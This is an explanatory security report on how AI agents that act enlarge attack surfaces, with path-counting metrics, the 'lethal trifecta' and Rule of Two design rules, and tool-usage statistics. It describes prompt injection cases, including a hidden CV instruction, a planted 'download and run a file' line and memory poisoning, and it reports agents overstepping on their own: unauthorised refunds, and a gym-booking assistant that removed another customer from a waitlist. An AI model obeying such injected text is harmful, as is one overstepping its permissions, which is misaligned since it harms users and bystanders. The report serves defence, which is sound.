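# How AI agents that take actions enlarge the public attack surface in finance, logistics and public services

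## What changes when an AI system acts instead of answering?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and using tools over several steps. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, whereas an agent can issue the payment, edit the database record or send the email itself. This makes agents useful for much office work, but it also gives outsiders new ways to reach the systems behind an agent. An agent's mistakes can also harm other people by changing their bank balances, delivery schedules and benefit files.

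*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, covers systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It does not cover chatbots that only look things up before they reply.

### The agent loop

The language model inside an agent still only produces text. Ordinary software around it, which NIST calls scaffolding, turns some of that text into actions. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of agent security, describes a repeating cycle in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes it and updates its state. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model writes the name of a tool and its inputs. The software then runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the model plans again. The cycle ends when the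 agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue.

An AI agent can act without a person approving each step. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes agents as systems meant to run without continuous human intervention. Some agents also create sub-agents to handle parts of a task.

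A tool is a function that an agent can call, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorts tools by their direct effect: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. According to Stein, an agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user but cannot carry out the harmful act itself. Stein estimates from download counts that action tools made up 65% of tool use in February 2026. These tools vary in breadth. Some do one thing, such as sending cryptocurrency through one exchange, while others control a mouse and keyboard and can do most of what a person could do at that computer.

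The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through that standard. Most tools reach other systems through an API, an interface for requesting data or actions from another program. Those systems usually require a credential, meaning a password, key or token that grants access. A credential's scope is what it allows its holder to do. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, organisations often set the scope too wide at the design stage, for example by letting a calendar assistant read everybody's meetings or an email assistant write to any inbox.

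### One refund, two systems

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a jacket arrived torn and asks whether they can have a refund. The shop's first system only answers questions. It finds the returns policy and replies that customers may claim a refund within thirty days. Two groups can influence that reply, the customer who types the question and the staff who maintain the policy page. The system cannot change anything outside the conversation. If the reply is wrong, the customer is the one who notices the mistake, though perhaps not at once.

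Wrong answers can still be expensive. CMSWire recounts that a tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's false statements after the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In July 2026 the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended a support agent over a single exchange. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* that an email with a typo had announced a price of $69.50 for 24 rolls instead of 48. When the customer asked about the apparent doubling in price, the agent confirmed it. The harm came from a false statement, which a person could correct with another message.

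The shop's second system issues the refund itself. It plans, then calls a perception tool to look up the order. The result contains the price, the delivery date, a note from the courier and the customer's earlier messages. The system plans again, finds that the claim falls within thirty days, and calls the payment provider's API with the order number and an amount, using the shop's credential. It reads the confirmation and writes to the customer. This system is an internal agent, run by the organisation whose systems it uses. If the customer had used a personal AI assistant to claim the money, that assistant would be a third-party agent, one that comes from outside the organisation, often on a customer's behalf.

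Many more people can now influence the outcome: the courier through the delivery note, anyone else whose text ends up in the order record, and the supplier of any component the shop has plugged in. The system can change the shop's bank balance and the order record. The customer is best placed to notice a mistake, but may have no reason to report receiving too much. The error then shows up in the accounts, where the people who find it never saw the conversation.

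A customer-service agent apparently ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own, according to Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice-president for security software, whose account was relayed by Digital Today. The report is second-hand, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical attack by an outsider. A company runs an agent that sorts support tickets, and adds a third-party scheduling component without reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent relies on permissions that it checked only once, at start-up, the attacker can use account functions that should require a fresh check each time, and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

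The shop can respond with server-side checks and action logs. A server-side check is a rule that the system receiving a request enforces, whatever the sender intended or was told. For example, the payment system might reject any refund larger than the order, or any second refund on the same order, no matter what message the agent had received. An action log records what the agent read, which tools it called with what inputs, under whose authority, and what resulted. However, when an attacker works through a trusted agent, the log entries carry that agent's name and look legitimate, as the same guidance illustrates with a story about a procurement agent.

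### Attack surface and failure points

NIST's security glossary defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The public attack surface is the part that people with no special access can reach, such as web pages, inboxes, forms and open interfaces. For the refund agent, this includes the chat window and any page or document that a stranger can edit and the agent may read.

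Reading and acting enlarge an agent's attack surface in different ways. Stein argues that an agent that browses the open web is more likely to encounter manipulative text. The agent can carry out a malicious instruction only if it has a tool for doing so. Giving a shop's refund agent a web browser therefore gives attackers more ways to reach it, while giving it a payment credential with broader permissions increases the damage a successful attack can do.

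The tools also bring ordinary software flaws. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks built the same investment assistant on two different agent frameworks, with tools that could read portfolios, trade shares and run code. They tried nine attack scenarios on both versions. Most of the weaknesses appeared in both, and the researchers traced them to insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools. In one scenario, a user reached another user's data by altering the reference in a request, because the tool did not check who owned the data. The remedy was to add that check to the tool's code.

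A failure point is a place where an agent's error or hijacking has an effect that someone outside the agent can observe. The courier's note is part of the attack surface because a stranger might write something hostile there, but nothing has gone wrong until the agent acts on it. The payment call is a failure point even without an attacker, because the agent may misread a date or invent an entitlement. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) makes the same observation about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models sometimes produce. Once the model has tools, an error in text can become a mistaken transaction or a corrupted database. A shop could therefore shut every stranger out of the refund agent's inputs and still have all its failure points.

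### Why a model can take data for an instruction

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. It is indirect when the text comes from a page, email or file rather than from the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. If the model complies, it has followed an instruction from someone who never had access to it.

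When a model can use tools, an attack passes through more steps and can do more harm. Dehghantanha describes a user who makes an ordinary request, asking a coding assistant to find a popular software project and set it up. An attacker has added a sentence to the project's description telling any AI that reads it to download and run a file. When the assistant fetches the description, the sentence becomes part of the text the model uses to plan. The model then calls the command-line tool, without the attacker ever having touched the user's machine.

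Confusion between data and commands is an old problem in engineering. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how Signaling System 7 fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field. Programmers fix it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database will never interpret the field's contents as a command.

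A language model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's message and the web page through one channel, as a single stream of tokens (words and fragments of words), and predicts the next token from everything so far. Developers label the parts of the stream so that a model can learn to follow the user's instructions and treat a tool's output only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different labels and trained a classifier on the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the trace that each label leaves. When they applied it to a conversation with the correct labels, it gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of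 being reasoning. The figure was still 85% when the entire conversation was relabelled as the user's words, so the models were identifying the speaker by the style of the text.

This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most. In a related test, crude injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model, which Ye and colleagues read as evidence that models have memorised familiar attacks. Text that imitated a more trusted source succeeded in 56% to 70% of cases. The targets were OpenAI models of the GPT-5 generation or earlier, so these rates may not carry over to newer models. The mechanism seems more likely to last, because it concerns how models represent their input.

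*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defined the separation of instructions from data and offered a way to estimate it without looking inside the model. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building the separation into a model's architecture, describes the procedure. The tester takes a task and a piece of data, inserts an unrelated instruction into one or the other, and compares the outputs. A model scores well if it obeys the inserted instruction in the task and ignores it in the data.

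It is an open question whether anyone can close the gap completely. David C doubts it, because current models have no inherent distinction between instructions and data that a fix could enforce, and he thinks training and labelling can only make attacks harder. The telephone precedent gives some hope that a redesign could work. Until then, he advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its powers. A designer should assume that an attacker who can reach the model has direct access to its tools. He also passes on the rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A refund agent that reads a stranger's email would then have no more power over the shop's money than the stranger has.

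### Three kinds of event

News reports about AI and security often group together events with different causes. NIST's request separates attacks on an agent's model from harm that an uncompromised model causes, and excludes the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. These distinctions also fit actual incidents fairly well.

In the first kind, an outsider hijacks an agent. At the end of May 2026, instructions spread on Telegram for tricking Meta's AI support assistant into resetting the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that vandals briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. According to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*, the attacker asked the assistant to attach a new email address to the account, and needed neither malware nor access to the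 victim's email. Instagram says it has fixed the fault. The attack also required no hidden text in a web page, which fits Palo Alto Networks' finding that attackers can sometimes compromise an agent without prompt injection, through requests that its instructions fail to rule out.

An agent can also err or overstep with no outsider involved. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. Without the user's approval, the assistant made changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. That customer had no connection with the agent.

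In the third kind, people use AI to attack ordinary systems, which need not use AI themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes in separate advice how attackers build models into their operations to automate reconnaissance and develop tools.

These cases can be hard for the affected organisation to tell apart. To the gym, an assistant that bypasses a booking rule and alters another customer's record would look much like an intruder. The cases differ in whose purpose the action served, and the gym's own records may not show that.

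Only hijackings and unprompted errors follow directly from deploying agents. A shop that withdrew its refund agent would no longer face either from its own agents, but it would remain exposed to attackers using AI tools. Those attackers make neglected flaws more dangerous. The Australian Signals Directorate tells providers of online services to expect agents that may find and exploit vulnerabilities at speed and scale. A refund form with a missing check might once have gone unnoticed for years because a person had to search patiently to find it.

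## How is an agent's attack surface counted?

Software engineers had a way to count attack surfaces long before language-model agents existed. In 2003, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed a method in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* for telling whether a new release of a system is more secure than the last one. They counted opportunities for attack, meaning features of a running system that attackers are likely to use, whether or not anyone knows of a flaw in them. Counting known bugs would miss undiscovered ones and give a trivial bug the same weight as a disastrous one.

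### The measure for ordinary software

Their list for Windows had twenty features, each with a weight. An open socket, where a program listens for network connections, added 1.0 to the score. A service, or background program, added 0.4, with a further 0.8 if it ran by default and 0.9 if it ran with administrator rights. The system's score was the sum. Windows NT 4.0 with its web server scored 598.3. Following Microsoft's security checklist, which meant disabling services and removing unnecessary accounts, lowered the score to 395.4. The Code Red worm did not affect machines in this locked-down state. This result is encouraging, but the weights were a matter of judgement and a single worm is limited evidence.

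Howard and colleagues advised against reading much into the total. A system with many open sockets and few weak file permissions can score the same as a system with the reverse, but the two need different repairs. They also thought it was a mistake to compare Windows with Linux this way, because their features and likely attackers differ. The measure works best for comparing two versions of the same system. Even then, a plain sum ignores how features interact. For example, a socket counted the same whether it belonged to an administrator's service or an ordinary user's, although the administrator's is more attackable.

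Wing later refined the measure with Pratyusa Manadhata. Their 2011 version counts methods (functions through which data enters or leaves the system), channels (connections such as sockets) and untrusted data items (such as files that outsiders can write and the system reads). Each item's weight is its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker must make to use it:

attack surface = ( Σ d(m)/e(m), Σ d(c)/e(c), Σ d(i)/e(i) )

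Here *m* runs over the methods, *c* over the channels and *i* over the untrusted data items, while *d* stands for damage potential and *e* for effort. The methods total is the sum, over every method an outsider could use, of the harm it could do divided by the effort needed to reach it. The totals for channels and data items are calculated the same way. Suppose a function has full control of the machine and an engineer scores its damage potential at 10. If anyone can call it, the effort is 1 and it adds 10 to the methods total. If only a logged-in administrator can call it, the effort might be 5, and it adds 2. The three totals stay separate because a function and a file have no common unit.

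### Where outsiders can reach an agent

An agent has functions, connections and files like any other program, so the old measure still applies to it. It also has parts that Windows did not have. In a table, Dehghantanha sorts the attack surface by those parts, gives the usual precondition for an attack on each, and shows where a successful attack can persist.

| Surface | What an attacker needs | Where the effect persists |
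|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A way to write to the agent, or to place content that it will read | The current session |
| Retrieval | Influence over the document collection, or an agent that draws on unvetted sources | The document index |
| Tools | A tool whose inputs the model controls and the tool checks poorly | The agent's workspace |
| Cloud APIs | A credential with too broad a scope | The credential |
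| Memory | Memory that the agent can write to | The stored memory |
| Other agents | A message system that is open or checks identity poorly | The network of agents |
| Supply chain | A component or plug-in that the agent's operator trusts | The channel for updates |

Many agents use retrieval, which means they search an indexed collection of documents before they answer and add the best matches to the text the model reads. An attacker can plant a document in that collection and wait for a query that brings it up. Planting one takes no special access if the collection copies public forums, but it usually takes an insider if the collection holds a company's private files. Even without a planted document, a search that ignores access rights can show users files they aren't allowed to open.

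Some of these surfaces are more public than others. Anyone who can send an email or publish a web page can attack through prompts, which is why Dehghantanha calls the preconditions for such attacks minimal. Tools and cloud APIs are mostly less exposed, and an outsider normally reaches them through the model, by prompt injection. The evidence is also uneven, since the attacks on tools and retrieval in Dehghantanha's survey come mostly from peer-reviewed work, while the proposed defences for networks of agents rest largely on preprints.

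### Counting paths from outsiders to actions

Counting channels and tools separately is misleading if a channel matters mainly because of the tools behind it. An assistant that reads a thousand strangers' web pages but can only answer questions would have a high channel count and no way to move money. Counting paths avoids this problem. A path consists of one channel that outsiders can write to and one action tool that text from that channel could lead the agent to use.

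In the refund example, the online shop's answering assistant has one such channel, the chat window, and no action tools, so outsiders have no path to an action. The refund agent might read four things that outsiders can write (chat messages, emails, courier notes and web pages) and have three action tools (for issuing refunds, editing order records and sending emails). Every channel could in principle lead to every tool, so the agent would have up to 4 × 3 = 12 paths.

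| System | Channels outsiders can write to | Action tools | Possible paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering assistant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refund agent | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Refund agent, one more channel | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Refund agent, one more action tool | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Refund agent, one more of each | 5 | 4 | 20 |

A new channel adds as many paths as the agent has action tools, and a new action tool adds as many as the agent has channels. The same addition therefore creates more paths on an agent that already has many tools or channels. If the shop lets its agent read product reviews, that creates three new paths, one for each action tool, whereas the same change to the answering assistant creates none because it has no action tools. The table gives upper limits, because the shop may have blocked some combinations, for example by never letting the agent issue a refund in a session where it has opened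 a web page.

A spending cap leaves the twelve paths in place but lowers the weight of those that lead to the refund tool. Suppose the shop scores the damage potential of its refund tool at 20 and of the other two tools at 5 each. It scores the effort of writing through chat or email at 1, and through courier notes or web pages at 2. Dividing damage by effort for each path and adding the twelve results gives 90. If the payment system then rejects refunds above a small daily total, the refund tool's damage score falls from 20 to 2 and the sum drops to 36. Another email inbox would have added 30 before the cap, and now adds 12. The scores are invented, but assigning them requires the shop to estimate the worst each tool could do. The cap has to limit the daily total and not just each refund, because an attacker could otherwise repeat a small refund all night.

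The count of pairs leaves out attacks that use two tools in sequence. Dehghantanha describes attackers who use one tool to prepare conditions for another, so that each step looks harmless alone. In the shop, a hijacked agent might first edit an order record to raise the price of a jacket from $80 to $800, and then refund $800. A server-side check that rejects any refund larger than the order would allow this, because the agent has already changed the order's price. The shop would do better to check the refund against the payment provider's record of what the customer paid.

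Dehghantanha also proposes a measure called privilege-escalation distance, which is the number of steps in the shortest route from any untrusted input to any privileged action. To find it, an engineer maps which parts of the system can influence which others. In the refund agent, a route runs from the email to the model to the payment call, which is two steps. An approval step between the model and the payment call would make it three, and a longer distance means more barriers. But because the measure uses only the shortest route, the distance for the whole agent stays at two if sending email also counts as a privileged action and still needs no approval. Every step also has the same length by default, so a clerk who approves everything without looking adds as much distance as one who reads each claim.

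### What memory adds

So far we have assumed that an attack takes effect in the session where it arrives. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, classifies attacks by whether they work within a single call to the model, last for a session, or build up across sessions. Another class, which includes attacks hidden in the model's training data, is not tied to any of these periods.

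Memory carries effects from one session into the next. Suppose that on Monday a stranger's email tells the refund agent that a certain customer has standing approval for refunds. The agent pays nothing that day, but it saves a summary of the email. On Thursday the customer asks for a refund, and the agent recalls the approval and pays. Thursday's messages contain nothing hostile. Since all four channels can write to memory, and anything in memory can influence all three action tools, memory can add as many as twelve delayed paths to the twelve immediate ones. The shop could wipe the memory after every session, but the agent would then lose its record of what it had promised customers.

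The best figure for how easily this works comes from MINJA, an attack that Chu describes. Using only ordinary queries to the agent, MINJA planted its entries in memory in 98.2% of attempts. That rate does not show how often a later session acts on a planted entry, which is the other half of the attack. Chu found no benchmark among the survey's 116 papers that tests attacks across sessions, so it is hard to tell whether defences are getting better. Chu sorted all the papers without a second reader, so the exact tallies are uncertain, but a few misplaced papers would not explain a complete absence of such tests.

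### Why a path count is not a probability

Harm depends on whether anyone tries an attack, whether the model follows the injected instructions and whether a later check stops the action, so twelve possible paths do not mean twelve expected incidents or twelve times the risk of one path. Two agents with the same number of paths could differ widely in risk, since the success rates that Ye and colleagues measured depended heavily on how the model perceived the injected text.

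The twelve paths run through the same model, and wording that works in an email will often work in a chat message too, so their chances of success can't be combined as if they were independent. If an attacker tried all twelve, and each had a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, with independent paths, but could be anywhere from 1% to 12% if the dependence between them was unknown. Howard and colleagues saw an advantage in their relative measure because it didn't require anyone to assign probabilities to attacks. The shop can likewise use the path count to check whether this month's agent gives outsiders more routes to the payment system than last month's did, but not to work out how much money to set aside.

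### Two rules for cutting paths

If agents could reliably refuse hostile instructions, the number of paths would matter much less. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, doubts that anyone can promise this yet. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. In his example, an attacker writes to an email assistant and asks it to forward the user's password-reset messages, then delete them from the inbox. The theft fails if the assistant lacks any one of the three properties.

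Willison reports that vendors who learned of such attacks on their products usually fixed them by blocking the route through which data left, rather than relying on the model to get better at resisting attacks. Vendors can't do this when users assemble their own agents. The Model Context Protocol encourages people to combine tools from different suppliers, and a combination can have all three properties even if no supplier intended it. A single tool can have them too. Willison cites an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read strangers' public comments, open private projects and publish changes.

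He is also suspicious of filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, twenty attempts would give the attacker a 64% chance of at least one success. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about access checks that rely on a language model. If a check is right 99% of the time, attackers have efficient methods of searching for the 1% of cases it gets wrong.

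Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and extends it from theft to actions. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act on its own. At a minimum, a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions. The wider third property matters for the refund agent because it could still pay a fraudster even if the shop kept it from leaking customer data by blocking its outgoing messages.

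The path count is zero for an agent without A, which has no channels that outsiders can write to, and for an agent without C, which has no action tools. An agent without B keeps all its paths, but they lead to nothing of value, as when it runs in a test environment with no real accounts. Meta's example is a research assistant that may visit any website and fill in forms, but only in an isolated browser without the user's logins.

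The refund agent has all three properties, and only C looks dispensable. The agent needs A because its job is to deal with the public, and it needs B to see the order and reach the payment system. Without C, it would prepare each refund for a member of staff to approve. The shop would keep much of the benefit, since looking up orders and policies takes most of the time, but the agent could no longer settle claims overnight on its own.

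### When a useful agent needs all three

The main objection to both rules is that they limit what agents can do. The blog post *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* argues that people have not yet grasped how restrictive the trifecta is. Its examples include invoices and customer records as private data, and supplier documents and customer emails as untrusted input. An agent that pays suppliers or answers complaints would routinely handle both. Meta concedes that its rule fits some highly sought-after uses badly, such as background work where stopping for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

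One reply is that an agent may not need all three properties at once. Meta allows it to switch from one pair to another within a session if the switch prevents hostile input from leading to harmful action. For example, an agent might gather material from the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because the web text stays in the session and may contain instructions. Long-term memory complicates both this approach and the simpler remedy of starting a new session. If the new session can read notes from the old one, those notes may include the untrusted text.

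Another reply is to grant permissions for each task rather than for the agent. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs access only to that issue and its comment box, not to the rest of the user's account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise separates the credential that admits an agent to a system from the actions it may take there. However, a person or program must work out the right permissions from a sentence of ordinary English, and must do it again when the user asks for something more. Clearing the agent's context before each new decision is safe, but the agent then loses track of its work.

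Designs called CaMeL and FIDES go further and control where data can flow. As Christodorescu and colleagues describe them, the agent first writes a short program for the whole task, and ordinary software analysis can then check whether the program matches what the user wanted. For a refund, the program might look up the order, compare the delivery date with the policy and call the payment tool. If the shop finalizes the program before the agent reads a courier's note, the note could supply a value but could not add a step. Such an agent could have all three properties without letting strangers choose its actions.

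How much a fixed plan helps depends on how much the agent must learn during the task. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents often have good reason to follow instructions they find while working, such as those in a tool's documentation. An agent summarising one issue may discover that it depends on another and sensibly read both. Technically, this is the same behaviour that makes prompt injection possible. A fixed plan suits refunds, where the steps hardly vary, much better than open-ended research. For such research, human approval remains the usual fallback, but Meta warns that people may confirm a request without reading it.

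Neither rule covers an agent that makes a mistake on its own, and Meta lists agent mistakes among the dangers its Rule of Two does not address. The gym-booking assistant could have satisfied that rule by taking instructions only from its user and still removed another customer from the waiting list.

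## How fast are agents gaining the power to act?

Nobody keeps a register of working agents, so researchers estimate what agents can do by counting the tools that developers publish for them. The most complete record over time is Stein's study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. It covers public MCP servers from November 2024, when the protocol came out, to February 2026.

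### The supply of public tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star (a user's bookmark), and added entries from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. This produced 73,338 candidates. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed documentation and unrelated code, and Stein kept only servers with clearly described tools. That left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools. The same model labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action, and reviewers with graduate degrees in machine learning agreed with its labels 81% of the time.

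The number of tools grew 36-fold, from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Monthly downloads grew faster, from about 80,000 to 14 million. Stein had download figures for only the 3,854 servers on npm and PyPI, the usual sources of JavaScript and Python packages. A download does not show that an agent ever called the tools. Some downloads are automatic, and a company that sets up a fresh machine for every software test might install the same server hundreds of times a week. The figures also leave out cached copies and private mirrors, so they can overstate or understate use. Stein relies on them for trends and relative shares, not for total use.

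For *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), the AI company Cohere collected 696,291 tools from 123,069 server listings in seven public directories in May 2026. That is almost four times Stein's total from three months earlier, but much of the difference is probably due to Cohere's wider search, since Stein left out GitHub projects without a star. The two totals therefore can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

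Cohere found that only 2.6% of its tools could carry out a whole task listed in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. That percentage measures how much work developers have automated, not how much agents can change. A tool that deletes one database record is plainly an action tool, but it would probably fail Cohere's test because deleting a record is only a step in a job.

Tools have also become easier to make. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. When a coding agent can produce a server in an afternoon, the number of servers is a weaker measure of how many people want one.

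### From reading to acting

Most published tools do not take actions. In Stein's collection, 36% were action tools and 51% were perception tools. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* cites a smaller count by the research firm Bloomberry, which found that 25% of 4,126 tools write data and 52% read it, and could not classify the rest.

Stein's figure of 65% for action tools weights tools by downloads, counting each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has eight tools that change files and two that read them, someone who installs it and only reads files still adds eight action uses and two perception uses to the total. The 65% is therefore closer to the share of newly installed tools that can change something than to the share of agents' work that does.

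The paper puts action tools' starting share of monthly downloads, in November 2024, at 27%, while Stein's blog post for the institute gives 24%. Both cover the same sixteen months, and neither explains the difference. Several other figures also differ slightly, so the post may use an earlier version of the data. In both, the share rose by about 40 percentage points.

A few products account for much of that rise. The top 1% of servers on npm (thirteen servers) received 79% of downloads there, and the top thirteen on PyPI received 43%. Stein attributes the shift mainly to general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads included the ability to act. A browser tool adds to both sides of the path count because it reads pages that strangers write and can submit forms.

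Companies that run their own MCP servers can see what agents actually call:

- Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, reports that nearly a third of the calls to its server are writes. With more than five million calls each working day, that means around 1.6 million changes a day.
- Sanity's *AI Content Operations Report* (2026) covers 1.46 million calls to a system for managing website content between September 2025 and April 2026. Half of them were writes.
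- Hjarni, a small note-keeping service, counted 26,510 calls in thirty days that created or changed a note, or 24% of its traffic.

Each company is describing its own customers and has a product to promote. Their shares are lower than Stein's partly because agents often look something up before changing it, and Sanity notes that every write on its server requires a read first. A low share of writes does not make an agent much safer, because an agent that reads nine records and changes one has the action tool available throughout, and an attacker may need it only once.

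None of the three companies reports how its share of writes has changed, so the evidence for a shift towards acting rests mainly on Stein's download data. Overall use has grown. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January. The foundation does not give the January level, and its figure combines reads with writes. OpenAI was also making connected tools easier to find at the time.

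### How many actions have a check on them

An agent with a powerful tool may still need a person's approval before using it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

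These proportions are reassuring, but Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the actions. When staff checked a sample, they found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is best read as an upper limit. Anthropic also could not distinguish real work from tests or see checks that customers had built into their own systems. The 0.8% of actions classified as irreversible still amounts to about 8,000 in this sample.

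People supervised difficult work less closely than easy work. Humans had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may suit programming, where people can test and revise the output before releasing it, but it would suit the refund agent less well because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

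### What the totals say about finance, logistics and public services

Stein's sector figures show how little of the recorded growth concerns these three sectors directly.

| Field of work | Tools | Share of tools | Share of server downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and other IT | 119,685 | 67% | 90% |
| Business management, finance and customer service | 31,882 | 18% | 5% |
| Government regulation and public safety | 3,423 | 2% | under 1% |
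| Transport and logistics | 1,358 | 1% | under 1% |

The institute's blog post gives finance and business a 14% share, which matches the paper's figure for servers; the paper's figure for tools is 18%. The category also covers customer service and general management. The number of servers with payment tools is a more specific sign of growth within it. Stein counted 1,578 in February 2026, up from only 47 in January 2025.

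Most of the tools are for programmers, and the table has no category for public services as a whole, so the 36-fold growth in tools doesn't measure growth in agents handling money, freight or benefits. Software engineering had a smaller share of Anthropic's sample, at nearly half of all calls, but no other field made up more than a few percent.

The small shares are not evidence of safety either. Banks and benefits offices often connect agents to their own systems without publishing the tools, and Cohere suspects that these unpublished tools lean towards back-office work. The labels can also be misleading, because a general browser tool may count as software in the table even when an agent uses it to book freight or fill in a government form. Stein expects tool counts to become less informative about particular sectors as such general tools spread.

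Agents' activity within a sector also varies. Finance and insurance companies used Sanity's server heavily, but 80% of their activity was looking things up. Those figures concern website content, so they don't show whether agents at the same companies move money.

### Open servers on the internet

Outsiders can reach a tool by influencing an agent, but an MCP server on the open internet may let them call the tool directly. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* explains that every MCP server uses the same opening exchange, so a single program can query any of them. Some servers require no login but use a stored credential to connect to the systems behind them, so a stranger who calls one acts with its owner's authority.

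People are already looking for these servers. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, examined fourteen days of logs from an ordinary small web host and found systematic searches for MCP servers, although the host had none.

Security researchers have also searched for MCP servers on the internet. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports a scan by the company Knostic, which Anvilogic's *No Auth, No Control* covered at the end of August 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on a scan by the risk-management company Bitsight. The largest count comes from *MCP Servers on the Internet* by Censys, a company that maps internet-connected systems. Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026) found fewer servers but tested them for flaws.

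| Date | Scan | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By August 2025 | Knostic | Searched Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices, and checked a sample by hand | 1,862 servers; all 119 in the sample listed their tools without a login |
| Reported December 2025 | Bitsight | Looked for exposed servers with no authorisation | Roughly 1,000 |
| 28 April 2026 | Censys | Asked each server to list its tools, and ran none of them | 12,520 services |
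| 6 May 2026 | Censys | Later count from the same scanning effort | More than 21,000 |
| July 2026 | Padilla | Gathered addresses from eleven sources and ran security tests | 640 servers confirmed, 414 tested, 68 reportable flaws |

These numbers do not form a growth curve. Censys had been collecting data for only four days before its first count, and much of the jump over the next eight days may reflect servers that its scanner had not yet reached. The other scans used different sources and definitions. Many servers are also short-lived. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed in one run, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Some may be made-up test systems or decoys for catching attackers. Censys interprets one server this way, which appeared on eighteen hosts and whose listed data seemed to contain many API keys.

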